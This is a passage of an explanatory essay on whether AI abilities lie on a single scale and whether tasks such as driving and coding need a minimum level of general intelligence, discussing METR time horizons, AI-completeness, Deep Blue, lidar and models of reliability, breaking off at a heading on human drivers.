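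Tesla's slower progress is harder to fit onto the same scale. In two years, a horizon that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, while one that doubles every 20 months grows about 2.3-fold. If both horizons depended on the same ability in the same way, they should have grown at similar rates. But Tesla's driving software is not a language model, and one company develops it for one purpose. Its slow improvement could reflect Tesla's choices about cameras, data and computing power as much as the nature of driving. METR also used a different method for Tesla, based on how long the system drives between failures, because that is already a natural measure of reliability.

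The Tesla result is evidence that AI advances at different speeds in different domains. It isn't evidence that a single system has two separate abilities, because no system in the comparison was scored on both driving and software. For the same reason, progress in coding doesn't establish that driving must be close. METR did not find clearly slower-than-exponential progress in any domain, but it had too few domains with short horizons to know whether those domains would catch up. It also suspected that benchmarks favor work AI is relatively good at, because tasks that are easy to run and score are easier to train on.

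### The argument that no single scale exists

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not expect better data to settle the question. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. By this definition, human intelligence is far more general than a chess program's but still limited, because most of our plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. The definition suits questions about driving and coding, since each is a set of goals in a particular environment.

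Chilson and Schwitzgebel then argue that being good at achieving some goals doesn't guarantee being good at achieving others. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who thought that people have a number of specific abilities rather than a single general one, and they point to animals that excel in their own niche and do badly outside it. They also ask why the ability to pick out objects in a cluttered scene should be measured on the same scale as the ability to solve verbal puzzles. For people and language models, this is the weakest part of the argument, because scores on human intelligence tests correlate, and those of language models correlate even more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel allow for this when they say that the weaker the correlations are, the more information a single scale discards.

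They next argue that there is no neutral way to list all possible goals and environments or to decide how much each should count. Someone could build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible formula could give a very different result. Suppose one system scores 90 on coding and 20 on driving, and another scores 50 and 70. If the tasks count equally, the second system wins by 60 to 55. If coding counts twice as much as driving, the first wins by 67 to 57, and nothing about the systems determines which weights are right.

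This step is persuasive for systems like these two, but it matters less when one system is better at everything. A system that scores 95 and 80 beats both of the others whatever the weights are. The higher the correlations between tasks, the more often one system leads on all or nearly all of them, and the less the weights matter. The factor analyses therefore answer part of the argument, because they show that reasonable ways of combining text benchmarks will produce fairly similar rankings of language models.

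The rankings are least reliable at the top, which is usually where people care about them most. Hardy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between models' ranks on the original leaderboard and their ranks on the general factor. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth on the general factor, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. Hardy and colleagues blame noise in the leaderboard for much of this, so the change in rankings may exaggerate how much the best models' abilities differ in kind. Still, a scale that separates strong models from weak ones may not show which strong model is best.

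Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that intelligence has a vast number of dimensions and that any reduction to one number is arbitrary. They call AI "strange intelligence" because they expect it to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Even if AI moved up a single scale from below human intelligence to above it, a system equal to people overall could be much better at some tasks and much worse at others. They compare this to hikers climbing a mountain, who all pass the three-quarter mark on the way to the top but may take different paths. But they don't think intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark, as it would on a single scale.

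Chilson and Schwitzgebel draw practical conclusions for both sides of debates about AI. They argue that if a program mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle, the error shows only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. A believer in a strict single scale might instead conclude that the program is far below human intelligence, because no person would make that mistake. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that a language model that beats the average person on an IQ test has not shown that it can cope with the wide range of situations people face. Both conclusions are mainly objections to the transfer claim. They are reasonable warnings about single tests, but one result can still carry information about others. When tests correlate at 0.73, a high score on one is a good reason to expect an above-average score on another.

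### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as playing chess, have been relatively easy to automate, while tasks people find easy, such as recognizing objects and moving around, have been hard to automate. The usual explanation is that our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so the human brain evolved to do both very well and without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are not especially good at it. We therefore underestimate how much computation seeing takes and overestimate how much chess takes. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that AI systems struggle to interpret everyday scenes reliably or to handle objects with dexterity.

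The paradox is a strong argument against putting people and computers on one strict scale. A small child can cross a cluttered room but can't do long division, and the reverse is true of a pocket calculator. The tests that Haznitrama and colleagues adapted show a milder reversal. People got about 81% of the image version of Raven's matrices right and only 43% to 44% of the text version, although the two versions had different items. The AI models generally did better with text.

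The paradox is still compatible with a scale that covers only AI. Perception might be harder than mathematics for all AI systems, so a single order of difficulty could fit every one of them, though it would differ from the human order. The one-scale claim would then survive for AI, and perhaps the threshold claim would too. But people could no longer estimate the thresholds in the most common way, which is to ask how hard humans find the task.

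The paradox describes a pattern in the AI that people have built so far, and perception need not remain difficult. Part of the pattern may come from training data, since engineers can collect enormous amounts of text and code, but examples of skilled movement are harder to record. If so, the order in which AI masters tasks could change with the data or methods, and it would not reveal how much intelligence each task needs.

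### What the replies rescue

Daniel Reeves, who writes AGI Friday, answered the general argument against a single scale before Chilson and Schwitzgebel's paper appeared. He borrowed his reply from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a satirical paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human. The paper argues that largeness might mean height, volume or weight, and people vary in all three, so nobody can say what "human-level largeness" is. It concludes that because there are countless ways to measure size, any future machine will be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, just as machines are today.

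The joke works because a truck is larger than a person by any sensible measure, even though "larger" is vague. Reeves argues that AI can likewise overtake people in intelligence, though it may be hard to tell when, just as it is hard to name the day on which a child becomes smarter than a chimpanzee. This supports a loose form of the one-scale claim, in which some systems rank clearly above others but many pairs have no definite order.

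The satire is also a fair criticism of one of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's predictions, that people will probably keep some advantages over even very capable machines. The many dimensions of intelligence can't establish this, because a machine could in principle be ahead on all the dimensions that matter to us. They also argue that AI is likely to have different strengths from people because its architecture is very different from the human brain's. That is plausible, but it is a forecast about engineering and could be wrong.

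The reply does not support the threshold claim. A truck can cross a river if it is low enough to fit under a low bridge on the way and light enough for the road over the river to hold it. Its overall size doesn't settle either question. Similarly, whether a system can drive depends on the particular abilities that driving uses. Overall intelligence is a useful guide only if those abilities rise with it, which researchers have to check for each task.

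Reeves also concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in a few specific ways. He argues that this stops mattering once people can reshape the world and chimpanzees survive only because people let them. This argument is about power, and it doesn't depend on abilities lying on a single scale or on each task having a minimum level of general intelligence.

Reeves developed his argument with Kenny Easwaran, a professor who began as his opponent and ended up agreeing with much of it. A comment under the post, apparently by Easwaran, describes their remaining disagreement. Its author expects that AI systems, however skilled, will always do some things that look incredibly dumb and are bad for the systems themselves, and that different systems will have different weaknesses. Systems with enough control over what they do will learn to avoid situations they handle badly, much as people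 turn on the light when they enter a dark room. But a system that attempts something very ambitious will run into some of its weaknesses anyway. The author thinks the risk to humanity remains, but will probably look stranger than most people imagine.

If this is right, a rough ranking of AI systems can hold despite lasting exceptions, and both the threshold claim and the transfer claim are doubtful. A highly capable system could still fail at a task that a weaker one does well. Its weaknesses might also be hard to notice, because it would seldom face situations that expose them.

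## What a minimum level of intelligence for a task could mean

The sentence "driving needs intelligence level X" has at least three readings. On the universal reading, no possible system below X can drive. On the current-methods reading, no system that engineers can build with today's methods can drive unless it reaches X, though future methods may lower that level. On the human reading, a person below X could not learn to drive.

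The universal reading implies the other two, because people and today's AI systems are both possible systems, but it doesn't follow from either of them. If researchers found that nobody who scored below 60 on some intelligence test had ever learned to drive, that would be good evidence for the human reading, but a machine doesn't have a human brain and may not share its limits. If many well-funded teams tried to build driverless cars and only systems above X succeeded, that would support the current-methods reading until the methods changed. The universal reading needs an argument that covers designs nobody has tried yet, and a single machine below X that drives would refute it.

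People often treat evidence for the human reading as evidence for the universal one. For example, a good driver can tell that a child on the pavement is about to run after a ball because the driver understands what children want. This doesn't show that a machine must understand it too, since a machine might do well enough with statistics about how small pedestrians near balls tend to move. To find out whether it would, researchers would have to study machines rather than human drivers.

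### AI-complete problems

Some researchers have held that certain tasks, which they call AI-complete, need full general intelligence. The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s by analogy with NP-complete problems. NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as finding a delivery route that visits every town within a given distance. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for one such problem would solve all of NP quickly. Nobody knows whether such a method exists, but the conversions are proven, and Richard Karp published them for 21 problems in 1972.

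The early lists of AI-complete problems came with no such proofs. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) quotes the 1991 Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, which gave two examples: seeing as well as a human and understanding language as well as a human. It reported that all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" these problems seemed to require. Those failures were evidence about the methods tried by 1991, but the dictionary used them to support a claim about any method. A 1992 encyclopedia added problem solving and reasoning to the list. It argued that understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge, so a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. This argument comes closer to covering all designs, but it doesn't show how to get from a language system to, say, a driver.

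Yampolskiy tried to supply the missing proofs. He counts a problem as an AI problem if some human mind can solve it. An AI problem is AI-complete if a computer can quickly convert every other AI problem into it. He starts with the Turing test, in which a machine has to answer a judge's questions as a person would. The judge can ask the machine to solve any problem that a person can solve, so a machine that can pass every such test can solve every AI problem.

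This works because the judge may ask anything, so the test already contains all the other problems. It also requires more than the usual Turing test, where a machine asked to prove a difficult theorem could admit defeat, as most people would. Polynomial time also doesn't guarantee an answer soon enough to be useful. For example, a machine can't drive if it needs an hour to work out how to steer around a cyclist, even though it has solved the problem in theory.

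Yampolskiy then argues that answering questions and understanding speech are AI-complete. He excludes chess, because a starting position on a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode most questions. He also lists likely candidates, without proofs: vision, machine translation and working out which sense of a word a writer means.

For driving, a proof of this kind would need a way to turn any question into a driving situation. A reader jokingly suggested one under *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, a 2022 forum post by kraemahz. A barrier suddenly appears in front of a fast car. It has two gates, each with a sign describing what will happen if the car goes through, so the car has to answer an ethical question by steering. If driving included every possible barrier of this sort, it would be as hard as answering every question with two possible answers. Ordinary roads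 don't have such barriers, so this proof fails for the driving people actually want cars to do.

Cognitive Medium's *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, a set of undated working notes, argues that no narrowly defined problem can be AI-complete. Even if a system translated difficult mathematics books perfectly and understood the mathematics, its users couldn't ask it questions and it couldn't prove theorems, because it would only turn one text into another. Engineers might be able to adapt it to do these things, but they would have to show that each adaptation works.

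This is a good objection to the idea that solving one such problem solves the rest, which is what "complete" means in the theory of computation. It is a weaker objection to minimum levels, since perfect translation might require a lot of intelligence that the system can't use for anything else. People rarely use the word in its technical sense. LessWrong's *AI-complete* notes that they usually use it to convey how difficult a problem is. Someone who calls driving AI-complete is probably expressing a belief about how hard it is, and using the term adds no evidence for that belief.

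### Chess and translation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. Programs that could do so would be "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry. He thought real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", meaning to step back from a task and consider it. His prediction covered every program built only for chess, and it was unusually clear what would refute it.

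Deep Blue refuted it by searching. A chess program of this kind lists the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on for several moves ahead. It then scores each resulting position and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Because the rules of chess define every legal move exactly, a fast computer can examine enormous numbers of positions without any of the understanding a person would bring to them.

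Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue in their 1996 match. Davis writes that Deep Blue could produce "a next move of extraordinary quality" but could do nothing else. It couldn't learn or think abstractly, and it couldn't say what checkmate was or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

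Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to find Deep Blue's weaknesses, the ability Hofstadter considered essential. But Davis also foresaw that a later program might win anyway, and Deep Blue won the rematch the following year, which showed that a machine could win without this kind of abstraction. Davis also argued that a reasoner with this ability can adapt to far more than chess. Kasparov's defeat doesn't refute that claim, because it is about what else a system can do.

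Hofstadter had changed his mind about chess by February 1996, when Deep Blue won the opening game of the first match. He said he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Kasparov was still a deep thinker, he said, but "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", just as one can fly without flapping wings. He had given up the claim that anything that plays chess must think, but still believed that people like Kasparov do. Years later, in a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's success revealed nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov sees the board. That is true, and for the same reason, studying how Kasparov plays couldn't have established what a machine would need.

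In 2007 Hofstadter added that he hadn't expected a champion to lose to "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture". He also hadn't expected a car to drive itself across the Nevada desert when one did. The car still seemed to him closer to a thermostat than to a human mind.

Machine translation, one of Yampolskiy's candidates, is a less clear-cut case. Cognitive Medium observes that translation services were already doing a serviceable job on many texts when general AI still seemed very far away. To translate a novel superbly, though, a translator may have to follow allusions and wordplay over hundreds of pages and judge how the author expected readers to feel about one character's effect on another. So the old belief that translation needs general AI was wrong about serviceable translation but may be right about the best literary translation. Because the older services could only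 translate, they are better evidence of how little intelligence is enough than today's large language models, which can do many other things.

### The reply that people misjudged the level

A defender of minimum levels can accept all this and say that chess needs less intelligence than Hofstadter thought. This is a fair point, since a wrong estimate of a quantity doesn't show that the quantity doesn't exist.

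However, the defender then has to say what the correct level for chess is. Deep Blue played chess very well but couldn't have taken a broad test of intelligence. If the scale measures general intelligence, the universal minimum for chess is therefore close to zero, which is too low to rule any system out. The same is true of any task that a sufficiently specialized machine can do. The defender could instead give Deep Blue a high score for its chess, but then chess skill is part of the measure, and it's no surprise that good chess players score highly.

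The reply also makes the threshold claim untestable if defenders lower the level every time a less intelligent system succeeds. To avoid this, they have to name the level in advance and measure intelligence with tests that leave out the task. For example, they could predict that no system will carry passengers across a city without a human driver until it matches the average adult on a broad set of reading and reasoning tests. Robotaxi software that can't take those tests would refute this prediction, unless the defenders had limited it to general-purpose systems from the start.

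Chess may make the defender's position look weaker than it is, because people remember the predictions that failed. Open-ended conversation supports the defender better. Programs built only for conversation never handled arbitrary subjects well. The systems that now do are large language models, which can also write code and solve mathematics problems. This is some evidence that conversation needs broad ability, at least with the methods people have tried.

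Even here, a small change in what counts as the task can matter a lot. Yampolskiy argues that answering questions is AI-complete, and so needs human-level intelligence, only if a question may refer back to earlier ones. If each question stands alone, he considers the problem "readily solvable" by machines such as IBM's Watson, which had done remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

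### Driving with help and driving anywhere

Makers of self-driving cars can change the driving task in similar ways. Waymo, which operates only in certain areas, gives its software all four kinds of help in the table. Lidar sensors measure distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses.

| Help | What the software no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Lidar | Estimate every distance from camera images |
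| A detailed map | Work out the layout of every road from scratch |
| A limited area | Handle the roads, weather and customs of other places |
| Remote assistance | Resolve every confusing situation alone |

Local customs can matter a lot in driving. A reader of kraemahz's post had heard that drivers in Karachi waiting at a red light on a quiet road will drive off if a motorcycle tries to stop beside them, because the rider may be a mugger. A self-driving car that operates only in Phoenix doesn't need to handle this.

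Remote assistance changes the task more fundamentally, because the help comes from a person with general intelligence. A car with remote helpers could succeed even if driving needed general intelligence, provided it recognized when to ask. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) propose a way to classify problems that includes a human in the computation. Yampolskiy describes the method as comparing how much of the work the human does with how much the machine does. For robotaxis, this suggests measuring the minutes of human help per thousand miles. If that number falls while the service area and conditions stay the same, the software is taking over more of the task, but we couldn't tell from the number whether the last few minutes need a different kind of ability.

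Lidar has caused the most argument. At a Tesla event in 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then in charge of the company's AI, told the audience that they had all driven there without shooting lasers out of their eyes. He called lidar a shortcut that "sidesteps the fundamental problem, the important problem of visual recognition", as quoted in InsideEVs' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Calls Lidar 'Fool's Errand,' Other Experts Agree*. People who think robotaxis are poor evidence about AI progress similarly argue that Waymo has replaced the task human drivers perform with an easier one, in which the driver can measure distances with lasers.

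This is partly true. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* describes two Mercedes sedans that the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns equipped with camera guidance in 1994. They could pass other traffic at up to 130 kilometers per hour, but they had to compare several video frames to judge how far away something was. If another car cut in sharply, they might not have enough time to do this. Lidar measures the distance directly, so the software doesn't have to infer it.

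But a car with lidar still has to predict what people will do. It also has to recognize objects by other means, since lidar, as Karpathy himself complained, has trouble telling a plastic bag from a tire. Even good sensors aren't enough to get a car to its destination. In 2004, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a driverless race over 142 miles of desert. The most successful entry, from Carnegie Mellon, carried cameras, lidar and radar but got stuck after 7.4 miles. A Stanford car won the following year's race by finishing a 132-mile course. Miller credits the win to software that combined the readings from all the car's sensors into one consistent picture.

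Whether a car with lidar does an easier task depends on whether the task specifies how the car must sense its surroundings. A passenger who wants to arrive safely has no reason to care how the car measures distance, but a researcher who wants to know whether machines can see as people do has good reason to exclude lidar. It is a mistake to say that driving needs general intelligence and then dismiss a car that can drive because it uses lidar, since this changes the claim to one about driving by sight, which is a narrower task.

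Karpathy's remark about his audience also shows only that eyes and a human brain are enough to drive, not that cameras and a much less capable computer are, as he wanted to prove. Someone could just as well use it to argue that driving by sight needs something close to human intelligence. Miller adds that people don't drive by vision alone, since they also hear sirens and feel the tires lose their grip.

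Driving with only cameras can be harder than driving with human eyes, which see better in low light. In 2016 and 2019, Teslas on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit the sides of white trucks in Florida, killing the Teslas' drivers. According to Miller, federal investigators found that the vision systems had failed to detect the trucks against a bright sky. If a camera doesn't record the difference between a truck and the sky, no system can recover it from that image, however intelligent it is. A more intelligent system might recognize that it can't see well and slow down, as people do in glare. The minimum level of intelligence for driving with cameras therefore depends on the quality of the cameras and on how slowly the car may go.

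Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, made a similar argument against detailed maps. He said that a car that depends on its map will fail when the road changes, and a car that can handle the change didn't need the map. This overlooks how useful a map can be on the many miles where nothing has changed. But it's a good point about minimum levels of intelligence, because a car that has to cope with every change needs much of the same ability with or without a map.

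If the task is to drive anywhere, more of these changes count. kraemahz lists situations such a car might face, including sinkholes, landslides, people who box it in and thieves who pose as road workers. One reader replied that people don't handle these attacks especially well either. Another pointed out that a car needs to make only the kinds of decisions people make within a few seconds, which leaves out much of what general intelligence can do. Both replies lower the level of intelligence that driving anywhere seems to need, the first by changing the standard from always responding well to responding about as well as a person would.

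### Writing a function and maintaining a program

Software tasks span the same range. At the easy end, a coding agent writes one function (a short piece of code that does one job, such as finding the latest date in a list), and someone has already written tests for it. The agent can run its code, see which tests fail and try again until they all pass. The tests replace some of the judgment a programmer would need, much as the exact rules of chess let Deep Blue search possible moves instead of understanding the game.

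In principle, this task needs no intelligence. A trivial program could write out every possible piece of code in order of length, run each for a limited time and stop at the first that passed the tests. It would be hopelessly slow, since there are 10^100 possible strings of 50 characters drawn from a set of 100. So a universal minimum for this task makes sense only with a limit on time and computing power. As computers get faster, the minimum could fall without any change in the task. The program might also meet the written standard with code that passes the tests but gives wrong answers on other dates.

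Maintaining a large program for years is much less well defined. Users ask for conflicting changes, and some depend on behavior that nobody wrote down. An agent may have to work out why an earlier programmer made an odd choice before it can safely remove the code. A bad decision may cause trouble only months later, with no test that links it to the cause. As with driving, people can make the task easier, here by keeping good records, writing thorough tests and having an experienced programmer answer the agent's questions. An agent that maintains a program with this help hasn't shown that it could take over a badly documented one alone.

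Even small assignments leave requirements unstated. In Yampolskiy's example, a teacher asks a student for a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The teacher doesn't say that it should reply within a minute, but students infer this from common sense. Yampolskiy defines programming as meeting every requirement, stated or unstated, of any description in ordinary language. He argues that a system able to do this could pass the Turing test, because one possible assignment is to write a program that answers a given remark as an average person would.

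On that definition, programming needs at least human-level intelligence, because a customer may ask for a program with that level of intelligence. Hardly any programmers get such a request, and an agent can fix bugs and add features for years without one, so Yampolskiy's argument doesn't set a minimum level for that work.

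## The last few percent of reliability: more of the same ability or a different one

A robotaxi that makes a serious mistake on 2% of its trips isn't fit for passengers. People disagree about how its makers should fix this. On the same-ability view, the software already has the kind of ability it needs, and more data, computing power and engineering will remove the remaining mistakes. On the missing-ability view, those trips require an ability the software lacks entirely, such as making sense of a scene unlike any it has encountered.

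The answer affects the claim that each task needs a minimum level of general intelligence. If the last few percent of reliability takes only more of the same ability, the level a car needs depends only on how many mistakes people will accept. If it takes a different ability, cars that lack it can't drive safely, however good they are at everything else. That ability might be general intelligence or something narrower, such as noticing that a scene is unfamiliar and slowing down.

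### The march of nines

Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, describes progress in a way that fits the same-ability view. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called self-driving a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, he said, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thought Tesla had got through two or three nines in his five years there.

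This is a recollection, and Karpathy didn't say whether he was counting miles, trips or something else. The number of nines depends on the unit. A car that drives 99.9% of miles without a failure (three nines) completes about 99% of ten-mile trips without one (two nines). If it makes 100 decisions per mile, it gets about 99.999% of them right (five nines). A tenfold cut in failures adds one nine in any of these units, so the claim about work per nine still makes sense, but nobody can say how many nines remain without choosing a unit.

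Karpathy became wary of demonstrations because of a ride in about 2014. A friend at Waymo arranged a drive around Palo Alto, which went perfectly, and Karpathy thought the product was very close. But a car that fails on one trip in ten will usually give a perfect ride, so one ride was little evidence of how many more nines of reliability the car needed. He expects the same gap between demonstration and product in software wherever mistakes can do serious harm, since one bug can expose the personal data of millions of people.

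The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the missing-ability view in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023). He argues that nobody can list all the odd things that happen on roads, so a car that learns from examples will always encounter something new. He quotes a 2016 interview in which he gave the example of a parade. A person who has seen few parades can still reason that there are a lot of people about and that it would be best to stop and wait, but a car that has learned to recognize individual pedestrians may not interpret the crowd correctly. Marcus wanted researchers to look for new methods because he thought more data would never fix this.

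Some evidence in his own article points the other way. In 2016 he listed snow and rain among the conditions that were difficult for driverless cars, but by 2023 he conceded that they were less of a problem. His newest example was a car that had got stuck in wet concrete. A single failure like this can't settle the question, because a car would drive into wet concrete whether it had been trained on too few examples of it or couldn't reason about it.

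### What a single ability predicts

In the Rasch model, a system's chance of success depends on its lead, meaning how far its ability exceeds the task's difficulty. Turning the formula around gives the lead needed for a success rate of P:

lead = ln(P / (1 − P))

| Success rate | Lead needed | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2.3 |
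| 99.99% | 9.2 | 2.3 |

Once success is common, each extra unit of ability divides the failure rate by about 2.72, so dividing it by ten takes about 2.3 units. If engineers raise ability by the same amount every year, each additional nine of reliability takes the same time, as Karpathy says it does. Reaching 99% or 99.9% requires no new kind of ability, so a long wait for the last nines isn't evidence that one is missing.

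The model doesn't include the resources needed to gain each unit of ability, though. If each unit took twice as much computing power as the one before, each nine would take about five times as much as the last.

Each extra nine of reliability also takes more ability on some tasks than on others. In the invented example of the two-parameter model, where driving had the flatter curve, each nine takes 4.6 units of ability for driving but only 1.15 for bug fixing. To go from 99% to 99.9% success, a system's ability must rise from 9.2 to 13.8 for driving and from 3.3 to 4.5 for bug fixing. Coding agents could therefore become dependable long before cars do, even if both depend on the same ability.

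### Time horizons at high success rates

METR's formula converts the same steps into task lengths. With the usual slope of 0.6, the tasks a system does 99% of the time are about 200 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and those it does 99.9% of the time are about 2,900 times shorter than that horizon.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simpler formula. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a person would take. The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive atom:

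P = 0.5^(task length / horizon)

An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task is a series of smaller ones, and an agent that gets one of them wrong rarely recovers. His formula fit METR's data about as well as METR's own, using one parameter per agent instead of two.

He has since given up the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton (2026) reanalyzed METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which statisticians often use for failures whose rate changes over time:

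P = 0.5^((task length / horizon)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's formula, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. This convinced Ord, who puts the typical value at about 0.6 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026).

The table applies the three formulas to a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours. Each number in brackets is the ten-hour horizon divided by the task's length.

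| Success rate | METR's formula, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 hours (5) | 3.2 hours (3) | 1.5 hours (7) |
| 99% | 3 minutes (200) | 9 minutes (69) | 31 seconds (1,200) |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds (2,900) | 52 seconds (690) | 0.7 seconds (54,000) |

The formulas roughly agree at 80% reliability but differ enormously at 99.9%. At 99%, Ord reports a larger gap than the table does, with the Weibull horizon a twentieth as long as the one from METR's formula. The results are also sensitive to small changes in k. Hamilton's values for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9, and the tasks a model completes 99% of the time would be about 1,200 times shorter than its 50% horizon at k = 0.6, but about 110 times shorter at k = 0.9.

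We can't tell from existing data which formula is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull formula fit seven language models better and METR's fit another seven better, because most of the data come from tasks where success is neither very likely nor very unlikely. He estimates that telling the formulas apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, far more than METR has. This is partly why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks and could change if a few of them were faulty. An estimate of a system's 99.9% horizon depends mostly on the choice of formula.

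Ord's original formula does convert the march of nines into calendar time. A nine takes 3.3 doublings of the horizon, so if horizons double every seven months, each nine takes about two years. A constant failure rate is a natural assumption for driving, because a long drive is many short drives in a row. METR made this assumption for Tesla's driver assistance, and the slow doubling it found works out to roughly five and a half years per nine. That is much slower than Karpathy's two or three nines in five years. Progress may have slowed after he left, or he may have been counting something else. METR's figure is also rough, because it comes from surveys and apps that record when drivers take over.

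Hamilton also found a possible sign that AI models lack an ability people have. For people, k is about 0.37, which means their failure rate falls faster during a task than AI models' does. If a person and an AI model with a k of 0.6 had the same 50% horizon, the person would succeed on about 22% of tasks eight times that long, compared with 9% for the model. Hamilton interprets this to mean that people who understand a task well enough to start it rarely fail later, because they correct their mistakes. Larger AI models have a lower failure rate overall, but he found no link between size and k, so scaling up may not provide this ability.

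Ord gives a more mundane explanation. METR's human results pool many people, and the weaker ones fail early. Those still working after several hours are mostly the stronger people, so the failure rate falls even if nobody is good at recovering from mistakes. Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect, for AI models as well as people. Hamilton warns against reading much into k, since he had little data on the weaker models.

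### A ceiling on success

The missing-ability view also has an exact form. Suppose 2% of trips contain a situation that requires a second ability, and the car doesn't have it. The car fails on all of those trips, so

success rate = 0.98 × success rate on ordinary trips

When the car handles 90% of ordinary trips, it succeeds on 88.2% of all trips. At 99% it succeeds on 97.0%, at 99.9% on 97.9%, and at 99.99% on just under 98%. The first tenfold cut in ordinary failures reduces total failures to about a quarter. The next reduces them by less than a third, and the one after that makes almost no difference. Engineers who saw only the early improvement would have no reason to expect success to level off at 98%.

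However, a single ability can produce a curve that looks the same for a long time. Suppose ordinary trips have a difficulty of 0 on the Rasch scale, and the rare 2% of trips require no other ability but have a difficulty of 10.

| Ability | Success if the rare trips are just harder | Success if they need a missing ability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 8 | 98.2% | 98.0% |
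| 10 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| 14 | 99.96% | 98.0% |

Between abilities of 6 and 8, both cars seem to be stuck. The difference shows only when ability rises further and one car becomes more reliable while the other doesn't. Giving up before then risks concluding too early that an ability is missing, but continuing risks paying for more data that can't help.

METR's data are consistent with a ceiling on reliability. METR tried a version of its formula that capped every system's success rate at 99.5%, and this version predicted results on left-out tasks about as well as the uncapped one. METR based the 99.5% figure loosely on research suggesting that people fail one trivial task in every 100 or 200. People clearly have the abilities that trivial tasks require, so a ceiling can come from occasional lapses as well as from missing abilities.

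### Many kinds of rare situation

The ceiling model treats the difficult trips as one group, but the long tail consists of many kinds of situation, some far rarer than others. Suppose a car always fails in the kinds its engineers haven't dealt with and never in the rest. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Number of kinds | How often each kind occurs | Share of trips affected | Trips needed to meet 95% of the kinds |
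|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 trip in 1,000 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 100 | 1 trip in 100,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 trip in 10 million | 0.01% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 1 trip in 1 billion | 0.001% | 3 billion |

At first the car succeeds on 98.9% of trips. Ten repairs raise this to about 99.9%, the next hundred to 99.99% and the next thousand to 99.999%. There is no ceiling on reliability, and the engineers never need a new kind of ability. But each additional nine takes ten times as many repairs and a hundred times as much driving as the one before.

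This differs from the march Karpathy describes, in which every nine takes the same work. For the work to stay constant, something has to make up for the growing rarity. The company might collect data from a much larger fleet each year, or each repair might fix many related kinds at once. Or the tail might have a different shape. If all the rare kinds were equally common, say 10,000 kinds that each occur on one trip in a million, every 2.3 million trips would cut the share of trips with an unseen kind by a factor of ten. So if the work per nine is constant, that depends on the roads and the engineering, and it could stop being true.

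The example also shows that reliability need not have a ceiling just because, as Marcus says, "there's always something new." A car can keep meeting new situations forever and still become as reliable as anyone likes, provided they make up a shrinking share of its trips. After three billion trips, the car in the example still hasn't met about 500 of the rarest kinds of situation, but together these affect only one trip in two million.

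Reasoning would still be very useful to this car. If it could work out what to do in nine out of ten new situations, its success rate would rise from 98.9% to about 99.9% without any repairs, and at every later stage it would fail about a tenth as often as it would without reasoning. So even if Marcus is wrong that cars need to reason about new situations, he could be right that teaching them to do so is the easiest way to make them reliable.

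### How reliable human drivers are

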